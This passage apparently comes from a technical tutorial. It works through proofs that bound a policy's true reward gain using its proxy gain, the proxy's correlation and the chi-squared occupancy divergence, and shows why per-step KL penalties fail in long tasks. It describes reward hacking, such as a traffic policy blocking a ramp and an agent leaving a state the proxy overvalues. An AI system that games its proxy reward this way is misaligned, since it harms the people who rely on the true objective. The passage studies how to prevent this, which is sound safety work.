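A positive correlation under the reference policy does not by itself guarantee anything about a policy that behaves differently. In the invented traffic example, average speed has a correlation of 0.71 with the true reward, but a policy trained on it can still block the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that the correlation gives a guarantee if the designer knows how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy, measured by the chi-squared divergence between their occupancy measures. Liu and colleagues later proved a sharper version. Both proofs are short, and a reader can check each step by hand on a small example.

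### A modest change in traffic

Suppose training on average speed produces a policy that makes clear roads more common and congestion rarer, and never blocks the ramp.

| Situation | Reference share | Trained share | Shift | Standardized proxy | Standardized true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Steady traffic | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uneven merging | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.2 | 0 | −1 |
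| Congestion | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.6 | −1.41 | −1 |

The shift w is the density ratio minus one, so a shift of 0.8 on clear roads means that the trained policy spends 80% more time there than the reference policy. The standardized rewards, Z̃ for the proxy and Z for the true reward, are the two bracketed terms in Definition 4.1. Standardizing turns a speed of 60 mph into 1.41.

The guarantee involves three quantities:

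- The proxy gain G is the trained policy's proxy return minus the reference policy's, divided by σ̃. Here average speed rises from 40 to 47 mph, so G = 7 / 14.1 ≈ 0.495.
- The true gain T is the same difference for the true reward, divided by σ. Here the true return rises from −5 to −4.6, so T = 0.40.
- The root divergence D is the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Here the squared shifts are 0.64, 0, 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.26, so D ≈ 0.51.

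A designer can estimate G and D by running the two policies, but cannot compute T without the true reward. The aim is to find a lower bound on T in terms of G, D and r.

The change of measure from the first section turns all three quantities into averages over the reference policy's visits. Averaging the density ratio times Z̃ over those visits gives the trained policy's average of Z̃. Z̃ averages zero under the reference policy, so replacing the ratio with w, the ratio minus one, doesn't change the result. Therefore G is the average of w × Z̃, T is the average of w × Z, and D² is the average of w².

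### The proof of Theorem 5.1

The proof looks at the combination Z̃ − rZ. Its average under the reference policy is zero, because both parts average zero. Its variance is the variance of Z̃, plus r² times the variance of Z, minus 2r times their covariance. Both variances are 1 and the covariance is r, so the variance of the combination is

1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r²

In the traffic example, the combination takes the values 0.71, −0.71, 0.71 and −0.71. Its variance is 0.5, as expected for r = 0.71.

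Now multiply the combination by the shift and average. The result is G − rT. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the average square of one factor times the square root of the average square of the other. The average squares here are 1 − r² and D², so

G − rT ≤ √(1 − r²) × D

Rearranging gives Theorem 5.1:

T ≥ (1/r) × (G − √(1 − r²) × D)

For the traffic policy, the right-hand side is (0.495 − 0.707 × 0.51) / 0.707 ≈ 0.19. Without seeing the true reward, the designer can conclude that the true return rose by at least 0.19 standard deviations. The actual rise was 0.40.

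The proof uses the correlation r only through the variance 1 − r². If r is 1, that variance is zero and the true gain equals the proxy gain. As r falls, more of the proxy's variation is unrelated to the true reward, and a policy that moves far from the reference policy may get its proxy gain from that unrelated part.

If neither reward depends on the action, the same proof works with the share of time spent in each state instead of each state-action pair. This helps the designer because the divergence between state shares is never larger than the divergence between state-action shares. For instance, if an agent replaces one action with another that leads to the same state, the state-action shares change but the state shares don't.

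### Splitting the true reward in two

Liu and colleagues ask a slightly different question: among all rewards whose correlation with the proxy is r, which gives the trained policy the lowest true gain? Their answer is the best possible lower limit, and one can reach it by splitting the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a part that does not:

Z = rZ̃ + √(1 − r²) × H

Here H has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with the proxy. In the traffic example, rZ̃ is 1, 0, 0 and −1 in the four situations, which leaves 0, 1, −1 and 0 for the other part. Steady traffic and uneven merging both have an average speed of 40 mph but different true rewards, so this part is entirely the difference that average speed misses.

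Averaging both parts under the trained policy gives

T = rG + √(1 − r²) × (the trained policy's average of H)

For the traffic policy this is 0.35 + 0.05. The designer can compute the 0.35, but the 0.05 comes from spending slightly less time in uneven merging, and the designer does not know whether that helped or hurt.

How much could it have hurt? The shift splits in the same way, into G × Z̃ and a remainder e that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Since the average of w² is D² and the part that follows the proxy accounts for G² of it, the average of e² is D² − G². Only e contributes to the trained policy's average of H, because H is uncorrelated with Z̃. By Cauchy-Schwarz again, that average is at least −√(D² − G²). The result is Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues, with the true reward measured in standard deviations:

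T ≥ rG − √(1 − r²) × √(D² − G²)

For the traffic policy, the remainder e takes the values 0.1, 0, −0.2 and 0.1, and its mean square is 0.015. The bound is 0.35 − 0.707 × 0.122 ≈ 0.26, compared with 0.19 from Theorem 5.1.

G, D and r alone cannot give a better limit, because some true reward attains this one. For that reward, H points in exactly the opposite direction to e. In the traffic example, it gives −4.58 for a clear road, −5 for steady traffic, −3.85 for uneven merging and −6.58 for congestion. It has the same average, standard deviation and correlation with speed as the reward in the table, and under it the trained policy gains exactly 0.26. It strangely ranks uneven merging above a clear road, but the designer's three numbers do not rule it out.

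Liu and colleagues found the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for optimizing under constraints, but needed an extra argument to show that it was the worst. The allowed rewards all have the same variance, so they form the surface of a sphere rather than a solid region, and the usual theorems about convex problems do not apply. However, the trained policy's return is a linear function of the reward, and a linear function on a sphere levels off at only two points, its minimum and its maximum. The method therefore could not have stopped at a false minimum.

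### When the true reward is certain to rise

Say that a bound certifies a policy if it is above zero, because then the policy's true return must be higher than the reference policy's. The bound in Theorem 5.1 is above zero exactly when

G > √(1 − r²) × D

The sharper bound leads to the same condition. It is above zero when rG > √(1 − r²) × √(D² − G²), which requires G to be positive. Both sides are then non-negative, so squaring them keeps the inequality:

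r²G² > (1 − r²)(D² − G²)

Adding (1 − r²)G² to both sides gives G² > (1 − r²)D², and taking square roots gives the condition above. The two bounds therefore guarantee improvement for exactly the same policies and differ only in how much they guarantee. They meet at zero because the Cauchy-Schwarz step in Theorem 5.1 is an equality only when the shift is proportional to Z̃ − rZ, and a policy with that shift has zero true gain.

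We can picture the condition by treating the shift, the standardized proxy and the standardized true reward as three arrows, where the cosine of the angle between two arrows is their correlation over the reference policy's visits. The proxy and true reward arrows have length 1, and the angle between them has cosine r. The shift has length D, and its angle with the proxy has cosine G/D. The true gain is D times the cosine of the angle between the shift and the true reward. That angle is at most the sum of the other two, so the true gain must be positive if the two known angles add up to less than 90 degrees.

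For the traffic policy, the angles are 14 and 45 degrees, so the shift is at most 59 degrees from the true reward. Multiplying 0.51 by the cosine of 59 degrees gives 0.26, which is the sharper bound again. *When is correlation transitive*, a post on LessWrong, proves the same inequality for any three variables. If one pair has correlation a and another has correlation b, the remaining pair has a correlation of at least ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

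The ratio G/D cannot exceed 1, since it is a correlation. It measures how much of the trained policy's departure from the reference policy went into raising the proxy. The table gives the ratio required for certification and the corresponding angle. For a policy that has gained one standard deviation of proxy reward, the last column gives the chi-squared divergence below which the gain is certified.

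| Correlation r | Ratio G/D must exceed | Angle between shift and proxy must be below | Divergence must be below, for G = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 17° | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 30° | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 44° | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 64° | 5.26 |

A proxy gain of one standard deviation needs a divergence of at least 1, because G cannot exceed D. With r = 0.3, the value that Liu and colleagues set for their traffic environment, the guarantee holds only if the divergence is between 1 and 1.10, so almost nothing about the policy may change except what raises the proxy. With r = 0.9, the allowed range is much wider.

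A policy with a proxy gain of 0.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.5 has a root divergence of 0.707, so its ratio is 0.6 / 0.707 ≈ 0.85.

| Correlation r | Required ratio | Theorem 5.1 | Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

At r = 0.8, Theorem 5.1 gives (0.6 − 0.6 × 0.707) / 0.8 ≈ 0.22, and Theorem 1 gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × √(0.5 − 0.36) ≈ 0.26. At r = 0.5 both bounds are slightly negative, so this policy may have lowered the true reward, but only slightly.

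A designer who does not know r can solve the condition for it. A policy is certified if r is greater than √(1 − (G/D)²), which is 0.53 for this policy and 0.24 for the traffic policy. It may be easier to argue that a proxy's correlation is above 0.24 than to give its exact value.

A negative bound does not mean that the true reward probably fell. *When is correlation transitive* works out the average case. If the three arrows point in random directions apart from the two known angles, the expected correlation between shift and true reward is the product of the other two correlations, so the expected true gain is rG. For the policy above with r = 0.5, that is +0.3, compared with a worst case of −0.02. But the post's author notes in a comment that the product is a sensible estimate only when nothing else is known about what drives the correlations. Designers do know something about reward hacking.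 With the blocked ramp, for instance, the same event raises the proxy and destroys the true reward. The random-direction estimate leaves out this kind of link, which hard optimization on a proxy tends to find.

### Why a weak proxy earns no bonus

The factor 1/r in Theorem 5.1 looks odd, because dividing by a smaller r makes a positive number larger. It seems to follow that a less accurate proxy guarantees a bigger improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues raise this puzzle and answer it with Lemma A.2. Since G is at most D, the bound can be at most

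((1 − √(1 − r²)) / r) × D

The factor in front of D rises with r, from about r/2 when r is small to 1 at r = 1. It is 0.15 at r = 0.3, 0.27 at r = 0.5 and 0.63 at r = 0.9. For a given departure from the reference policy, the largest guarantee the theorem can give is therefore smaller when the proxy is weaker.

The lemma concerns the ceiling, but a higher correlation also raises the bound for each individual policy if G and D stay fixed. The derivative of the bound with respect to r is (D/√(1 − r²) − G) / r², which is positive because D is at least G. In the example table, the bound rises from −0.25 to 0.32 down the column. As r falls, the penalty √(1 − r²) × D grows, and this outweighs the effect of dividing by a smaller r.

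Theorem 1 has a simpler ceiling, r × D. A policy reaches it when its shift is exactly proportional to the standardized proxy, so its true gain is then exactly r × D. Success conditioning, a familiar training method, produces such a shift. An engineer runs the reference policy, keeps only the attempts that succeeded and trains the agent to imitate them. Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, which pass an automated check with probability 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The answers' shares of the passing attempts are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so their density ratios are 2, 1, 1 and 0, each twice the answer's pass rate. The divergence is 0.5 and D is its square root, 0.707, so the true gain is r × 0.707, whatever the true reward is. With a correlation of 0.8 the imitating agent gains 0.57 standard deviations, and with 0.3 it gains 0.21.

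### Where the reference policy never goes

Both theorems require that the trained policy visits only state-action pairs that the reference policy also visits. If it visits any others, the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low, as Liu and colleagues point out.

Even a little time in such a place can make a policy worse than the reference policy. Suppose the traffic policy spends 1% of its time with the ramp blocked and the rest as before. Average speed rises slightly, to 0.99 × 47 + 0.01 × 70 ≈ 47.2 mph. The true return falls to 0.99 × (−4.6) + 0.01 × (−60) ≈ −5.15, which is below the reference policy's −5, so this is reward hacking. The correlation is still 0.71, because it depends only on the reference policy. But the chi-squared divergence is now infinite, so the policy cannot satisfy the condition for certification.

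If the reference policy visits the bad state rarely instead of never, the theorems apply, and the divergence, rather than the support condition, limits how often the trained policy can visit that state. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) derives the limit. If the reference policy takes some action with probability δ and the trained policy takes it with probability p, the divergence is at least (p − δ)²/δ, so p can be at most δ + √(δ × divergence). For a fixed divergence, this limit shrinks to zero as δ does. The inequality also holds for states if δ and p are the shares of time the two policies spend in a state. With the traffic policy's divergence of 0.26, a state that the reference policy visits one step in a million can take up at most 0.05% of the trained policy's time.

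If the reference drivers block the ramp 0.1% of the time, r falls to 0.29, and certification requires a ratio G/D of 0.96. Suppose an agent moves some of its time to the blocked ramp and leaves everything else in proportion. For each 1% of time it moves, the proxy gain G rises by about 0.021 standard deviations and the root divergence D by about 0.32, so G/D is 0.07. The ratio stays the same however much time the agent moves, so this bad policy is never certified.

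Designers could ensure that the condition holds by adding some randomness to the reference policy, so that it visits everything occasionally. For example, the reference policy in the tomato grid takes a random action 10% of the time. But rare disasters then count toward the correlation, as in the fall from 0.71 to 0.29. A lower correlation makes every policy harder to certify, including harmless ones.

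### Improvements that the bounds miss

Certification is sufficient for improvement but not necessary. In some problems, no policy can be certified. This happens when the reference policy is already optimal for the proxy, because no policy then has a positive proxy gain. It also happens when the only way to do better passes through a state that the reference policy never visits.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a stronger result in Lemma A.3. For every r between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which some policy raises both rewards and only does things the reference policy sometimes does, yet Theorem 5.1 certifies no policy. For r = 0.5, their problem is small enough to check. Two thirds of the time, the agent sees prompt 1 and chooses between two responses, which the reference policy picks with equal probability. One third of the time, it sees prompt 2, where only one response is possible.

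| Prompt and response | Reference share | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, good response | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt 1, bad response | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |
| Prompt 2, only response | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

Both rewards average zero and have variance 2/3, and their average product is 1/3, so r = 0.5. An agent that always gives the good response raises the true return from 0 to 2/3 and the proxy return from 0 to 1/3. In standard deviations, T is 0.82 and G is 0.41. The divergence is 2/3, so D is 0.82 and G/D is 0.5, below the required 0.87. Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on T of only −0.41, although this policy is the best one available. Any partial move toward the good response has the same G/D, so it also falls below 0.87.

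The problem comes from prompt 2. Much of the proxy's variation is the gap between prompts, which the agent cannot influence, and this variation lowers r and the ratio G/D without affecting any decision. Reward models with prompt-dependent offsets, described in the previous section, have the same weakness, and a similar fix works here, which is to subtract each prompt's average from its true and proxy rewards. The true rewards stay at 1, −1 and 0, and the proxy becomes 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The correlation is now 1, no policy's advantage over another has changed, and the theorem guarantees that the good policy gains at least 0.82, which is its actual gain. In the problems that Laidlaw and colleagues build for other values of r, the agent also has a choice in only one state, so the same subtraction fixes them. In tasks with many steps, the agent's actions affect which states it reaches, so a designer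 cannot simply subtract each state's average and would need a correction like the standard form of the EPIC distance.

Lemma A.4 states that for every r between 0 and 1 there is a problem in which the bound can be positive and the policy that maximizes it is also the best policy for the true reward. When the agent gives one response more often, it must give another less often, but the printed proof mistakenly counts only one of these changes in the divergence. With both counted, the ratio G/D in the proof's example is √((1 + r)/2), which exceeds the required √(1 − r²) only if r is above 0.5.

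A different example proves the lemma in full. Half the time the agent chooses between a good and a bad response, worth 1 and −1 under both rewards, and the reference policy picks each equally often. The other half of the time the agent has no choice, and the true reward is 3 or −3 with equal probability while the proxy is 0. The correlation is 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. Always choosing the good response gives G = D = 0.71, so the ratio is 1 and the policy is certified. Theorem 5.1 gives a bound of 0.11 and Theorem 1 gives 0.22, and the true gain is 0.22. Changing the size of the ±3 reward can give any correlation between 0 and 1, and the ratio stays at 1.

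The two lemmas together show that the existence of a safe improvement depends on whether the agent can raise the proxy without changing much else, not on r alone. A correlation of 0.32 is enough if the proxy varies only where the agent has a choice, but 0.5 can be too low if most of the proxy's variation is outside the agent's control. Laidlaw and colleagues found no general condition for when the bound can rise above zero, and rely on their experiments to show that improvement is often possible in practice.

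### Maximizing the bound

Training can use the bound as its objective. Multiplying Theorem 5.1's bound by rσ̃ and dropping a constant leaves the proxy return minus a penalty:

J(π, R̃) − λ × D, with λ = σ̃ × √(1 − r²)

The reference policy has G = 0 and D = 0, so its bound is zero. A policy that maximizes the bound therefore has a bound of at least zero, and its true return is at least the reference policy's. In this sense, Laidlaw and colleagues can provably avoid reward hacking even in problems like the one in Lemma A.3, where the agent can do no better than copy the reference policy. A training run that stops short of the maximum has the same protection if its measured bound is at least zero.

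The protection depends on the r that the designer uses to set λ. If the designer of the example policy believes that r is 0.8 when it is really 0.5, the calculated bound is 0.22, but the true return may have fallen. Setting r too low is safe but limits improvement, since the larger penalty keeps the agent closer to the reference policy.

Avoiding reward hacking is also a modest standard when the reference policy is poor. By Corollary A.1, if the reference policy's true return is within ε standard deviations of the best possible, the trained policy's is within ε minus the bound, because the trained policy improves on the reference policy by at least the bound. In the traffic example, if the best possible policy always has clear roads or steady traffic, its true return is −4. The reference policy's return of −5 is one standard deviation short, so ε = 1. With the sharper bound of 0.26, the trained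 policy is at most 0.74 standard deviations short, and it is actually 0.6 short. In the pandemic simulator, training on the true reward did far better than the reference policy, so ε is large unless the true reward varies a great deal from step to step. If ε is large, the bound must also be large to guarantee that the trained policy is near the best.

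## Why limiting changes in action probabilities is not enough

The objective that maximizes the bound penalizes D, the root divergence between occupancy measures. Most training methods instead penalize how far the agent's action probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, which is easier to measure. An engineer can compute both policies' probabilities for any action and compare them exactly, but can't do the same for occupancy measures because they also depend on how the environment responds.

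Laidlaw and colleagues write the usual penalty as

λ × (1 − γ) × the expected value of [KL₀ + γ KL₁ + γ² KL₂ + …]

KL₀, KL₁ and so on are the KL divergences between the two policies' action probabilities in the state the trained policy reaches at each step. The factor (1 − γ) turns the sum into a weighted average per step, as it does for the normalized return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives the same expression as its example of a penalty. This penalty works well for language models that answer a single prompt, where action-level and occupancy divergences coincide. For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Theorem A.5 that such a penalty cannot guarantee that the true return stays above the reference policy's.

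### Leaving one state twice as often

The proof uses an environment with four states. The numbers here are for a correlation of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99. An agent in state 1, 2 or 4 stays there whatever it does. In state 3, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to state 4. The reference policy leaves state 3 with probability 0.01 per step, and the trained policy leaves it with probability 0.02.

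| State | Chance of starting there | True reward | Proxy | Reference share of time | Trained share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.375 | −1 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.24875 | 1 | −1 | 0.125 | 0.0835 |
| 4 | 0.00125 | −1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.1665 |

The proxy equals the true reward in states 1 and 2 and its negative in states 3 and 4. For example, state 3 could be a healthy patient on expensive insulin and state 4 a sick patient on very little, with a proxy that measures only the cost of the insulin. Under the reference policy, both rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation r is their average product, 0.375 + 0.375 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 0.5.

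The shares of time in state 3 come from the same sum as those for states A and B in the first section. The reference policy's share is 0.01 × 0.24875 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.125, and the trained policy's is 0.01 × 0.24875 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.0835. Training moves about 0.0415 of the policy's time from state 3 to state 4, which raises its proxy return from 0 to 0.083 and lowers its true return from 0 to −0.083. This is reward hacking under Definition 4.2.

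The action penalty barely registers the change. In state 3, the KL divergence between the action probabilities is

0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.99) ≈ 0.01386 − 0.00995 ≈ 0.0039

The two policies act identically in every other state, and the trained policy spends 8.35% of its time in state 3, so the average per step is about 0.00033.

A change of one percentage point in a probability has such a large effect because the agent faces the choice again at every step. With a discount of 0.99, a run lasts 100 steps on average. Under the reference policy, an agent in state 3 is about as likely to leave the state as to reach the end of its run there. Under the trained policy, it is about twice as likely to leave as to reach the end, so its chance of ending up in state 4 rises from about one half to about two thirds.

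### The coefficient depends on the discount

If training penalizes the average KL divergence with coefficient λ, the trained policy gains 0.083 in proxy reward and incurs a penalty of 0.00033λ. The penalty outweighs the gain only if λ is above about 250. This threshold depends on the discount factor γ, because the construction sets the reference policy's leaving probability to 1 − γ and the trained policy's to twice that.

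| Discount | Leaving probabilities | Action KL in state 3 | Proxy gain | Break-even coefficient on average action KL | Break-even coefficient on its square root | Break-even coefficient on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 21 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.0039 | 0.083 | 254 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 and 0.002 | 0.00039 | 0.083 | 2,584 | 14.7 | 0.5 |

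The damage is nearly the same in all three rows, but the coefficient needed to prevent it grows tenfold whenever the run gets ten times longer. A coefficient of 1,000 looks very cautious at a discount of 0.99 but fails at 0.999.

A coefficient of 254 is still too low at a discount of 0.99, because it makes only this one policy unprofitable. A policy that leaves state 3 with probability 0.011 gains 0.0118 in proxy reward at an average KL divergence of 0.0000058, so it takes a coefficient of about 2,000 to make that policy unprofitable. For small departures from the reference policy, the gain grows in proportion to the departure and the KL divergence grows with the square of the departure, so some small hack is profitable at any coefficient. Penalizing the square root of the average KL divergence removes this problem, and a coefficient of 5 then makes every such policy unprofitable at this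 discount, though longer runs need a larger one.

The last column is the same at every discount. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies' shares of time is 2 × 0.0415² / 0.125 ≈ 0.028, so D ≈ 0.166, and the proxy gain is half of D. The coefficient on D from Theorem 5.1 is 0.87 here, which is above the break-even value of 0.5 and does not depend on the length of the task.

The bounds of the previous section therefore refuse to certify the trained policy. Its ratio G/D is 0.5, and a correlation of 0.5 requires 0.87. Theorem 5.1 gives a lower limit of −0.12 on the true gain. The sharper bound gives

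0.5 × 0.083 − 0.866 × √(0.0276 − 0.0069) ≈ −0.083

which is exactly what happens to the true return. Of all the true rewards that have a correlation of 0.5 with this proxy, the one in the example is the worst for this policy. In terms of angles, the shift lies 60 degrees from the proxy, the proxy lies 60 degrees from the true reward, and the true reward lies the full 120 degrees from the shift.

A penalty on occupancy measures does not always lead to a good policy, which is harder than rejecting a bad one. In several small grid worlds, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) often found no penalty coefficient that ranked a policy trained on the true reward above both the reference policy and the reward-hacking policy.

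### What Theorem A.5 rules out

The theorem covers many more penalties than KL. An f-divergence is any measure of the form

the expected value, under the reference policy's action probabilities, of f(trained probability / reference probability)

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u ln u gives the KL divergence, f(u) = (u − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, and f(u) = |u − 1| / 2 gives the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The theorem also allows any strictly increasing function g of the average divergence, with g(0) = 0, so it includes square roots and any choice of coefficient. The objective is then

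proxy gain − g(average action divergence per step)

For any correlation r, divergence f and scaling g fixed in advance, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment, a reference policy and a pair of rewards with correlation r such that some trained policy has a positive objective but a lower true return than the reference policy. So no f and g chosen in advance are safe in every environment.

The proof is the four-state example with the discount moved close enough to 1. In state 3 the action divergence is

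γ f(2 − 1/γ) + (1 − γ) f(2)

The first term comes from the action of staying. As γ approaches 1, the probability ratio for staying, 2 − 1/γ, approaches 1, so f approaches 0. The second term comes from the action of leaving, whose probability doubles whatever the discount, but the term is weighted by only 1 − γ. Both terms therefore vanish as γ approaches 1, while the proxy gain is at least (1 − r)/8 whenever γ is at least one half. For γ close enough to 1, the penalty is smaller than the gain.

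The printed proof requires g to be small when the divergence is small. The theorem's conditions also allow a g that takes the same positive value at every nonzero divergence, which the proof doesn't cover. The theorem still holds for such a g, because multiplying the proxy by a large enough constant leaves r unchanged and makes the gain exceed that value. Any penalty that isn't scaled to the proxy's units can fail in this way. The four-state example is more informative because both rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so the failure comes only from the length of the task.

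By itself, the theorem proves only that a bad policy with a positive objective exists, and training might find a different one. In the four-state environment, finding a different one would not help, because the agent's only choice that matters is in state 3, and whatever it gains there in proxy reward it loses in true reward. The policy with the highest objective therefore also has a lower true return than the reference policy.

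A designer who knows the discount could still choose the penalty to match it. Other options are to add up the divergence over a run instead of averaging it, or to limit the divergence separately in every state.

### Adding up the divergence over a run

Dropping the factor (1 − γ) from the penalty turns the average into a discounted sum. In the four-state example, this sum is 0.038 at a discount of 0.9, 0.00033 / 0.01 ≈ 0.033 at 0.99, and 0.032 at 0.999, so it stays almost constant, as the damage does.

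This follows from a general fact. The discounted sum of action KL divergences is never smaller than the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. To see why, think again of a run that stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, and compare the probabilities that the two policies give to an entire run. The chances of the starting state, of each transition and of stopping are the same for both policies, so they cancel, and the ratio of the two probabilities is the product of the ratios for the individual actions. The logarithm of a product is a sum. Since a run reaches step t with probability γᵗ, the KL divergence between the two distributions over runs is exactly

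the expected value of [KL₀ + γ KL₁ + γ² KL₂ + …]

The occupancy measure is the distribution of the last state and action of each run. Keeping only this pair discards the rest of the run, and by the data-processing inequality, discarding information never increases a divergence. The KL divergence between occupancy measures is therefore at most the sum. In the example it is about 0.014, and the sum is 0.033.

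*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) proved the counterpart for runs of fixed length and showed that the inequality holds for every f-divergence between runs. It also showed that the KL divergence between runs of length T equals T times the average action KL. Theorem A.5 uses this factor of T.

A designer can compute the sum from action probabilities alone, so it is a practical way to cap the KL divergence between occupancy measures. But Theorem 5.1 requires a cap on the chi-squared divergence, and as the first section showed, capping the KL divergence does not cap the chi-squared divergence.

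### A limit in every state

Limiting the action chi-squared divergence to at most e in every state caps the occupancy chi-squared divergence, provided that e is small enough for the discount. The derivation again starts from the stopped runs. One plus the chi-squared divergence is the average of the squared density ratio under the reference policy, and for a whole run that ratio is the product of the action ratios.

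Consider runs that stop after t + 1 actions, which have probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. Given the state in which the agent takes its last action, the squared ratio for that action averages at most 1 + e. The same holds for the action before it, and so on back to the start, so the squared product averages at most (1 + e) to the power t + 1. Summing over all lengths gives

1 + chi-squared divergence ≤ (1 − γ)(1 + e) × [1 + γ(1 + e) + γ²(1 + e)² + …]

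The series converges if γ(1 + e) is below 1, and by the data-processing inequality the occupancy measures satisfy

chi-squared divergence ≤ (1 − γ)(1 + e) / (1 − γ(1 + e)) − 1 = e / (1 − γ(1 + e))

With e = 0.005 and a discount of 0.99, this is 0.005 / 0.00505 ≈ 0.99.

| Limit e in every state | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 1,000 |
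| 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.99 | No bound |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 100 | No bound |

The table shows why a designer must choose the limit based on the discount. A limit of e = 0.001 is strict at a discount of 0.99 but almost useless at 0.999. Theorem A.5 does not apply to a limit chosen this way, but the four-state example shows that any limit fixed before the discount is known can fail. The action chi-squared divergence in state 3 is 1/γ − 1, which drops below any given e as the discount approaches 1. At a discount of 0.99 it is 0.0101, the value of e at which γ(1 + e) reaches 1 and the bound disappears.

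With a suitable limit on changes in action probabilities, a designer can certify a policy without estimating any occupancy measure. If the discount is 0.99, r is 0.5 and e is 0.0005, the occupancy divergence is at most 0.053, so D is at most 0.23. Any measured proxy gain above 0.866 × 0.23 ≈ 0.20 standard deviations then guarantees an improvement in true reward.

The limit can be far stricter than necessary. With e = 0.005, the agent in the four-state environment may leave state 3 with a probability of at most 0.017. The occupancy chi-squared divergence is then about 0.017, although the bound allows 0.99. No general formula can give a tighter bound, however, because some environments reach it exactly. One example is an environment where the agent chooses heads or tails at every step and the state records all its choices so far. The reference policy chooses each with probability 0.5. If the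 trained policy chooses heads with probability about 0.535, the action divergence is 0.005 in every state and the occupancy divergence reaches the bound of 0.99. If that probability rises to 0.551, the occupancy divergence is infinite, because very long runs, though rare, dominate the average. The designer also has to enforce the limit in every state that the reference policy can reach, including states that rarely occur in training.

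### Small errors in long tasks

Researchers who train agents to copy an expert found the same effect much earlier. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors compound, because a mistake takes the learner to situations that the expert's demonstrations do not cover, where it makes more mistakes. Its bound on the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows with the square of the length of the task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result for a learner that errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert encounters. Such a learner can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, and in some problems the number of mistakes does grow this way.

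Suppose a learner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erring at each step until its first error, then errs at every later step. Over 100 steps it makes about 4.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if one error did not lead to others. Over 200 steps it makes about 18.8, nearly four times as many.

Ross and colleagues also identify when the effect is mild. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with at most u of extra loss, and the learner's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, then the total extra loss over a task of T steps is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the task's length. The four-state environment is harmful because state 4 has no exit. Suppose the agent instead returned from state 4 to state 3 with probability one half at every step. In the long run, about 2% of the time the reference policy spends in these two states would be in state 4. For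 the trained policy, which doubles the small probability of entering state 4, the share would be about 4%. An action penalty is therefore a better safeguard in environments where the effects of deviations fade than in those where they are permanent or accumulate.

The comparison with imitation understates the risk in one respect, because a learner that copies an expert makes mistakes by accident, while an agent trained on a proxy moves toward whatever the proxy overvalues. The trained policy in the example leaves state 3 more often because the proxy rewards leaving.

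A bound from work on reinforcement learning with safety limits expresses the same dependence on the discount. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that the difference between two policies' shares of time, added up over all states, satisfies

total difference ≤ (2γ / (1 − γ)) × the average total variation distance between their action probabilities

where one of the policies determines the states that enter the average. In the four-state example the total variation distance is 0.01 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere, so its average over the reference policy's time is 0.00125. The factor in front is 198, which gives a limit of 0.25 on the total difference. The actual difference is 0.083. At a discount of 0.999 the average distance is ten times smaller and the factor is ten times larger, so the limit is 0.25 again and the actual difference is still 0.083.

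Achiam and colleagues applied the bound to trust region methods, which update a policy in small steps and cap the average action KL divergence of each step. If the cap is δ, the worst possible loss of return in one step is proportional to √(2δ) × γ / (1 − γ)². Raising the discount from 0.99 to 0.999 with the same cap makes this loss about a hundred times larger, or ten times larger on the normalized scale. A large enough penalty in place of the cap would rule out any loss, but they observed that such penalties are steep when the discount is close to 1, so training might advance only in tiny steps. They chose the cap, which allows larger steps but gives a weaker guarantee. Designers who use action penalties to prevent reward hacking face the same choice between a coefficient too small to protect the true reward and one so large that the policy barely changes.

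### Slightly less insulin

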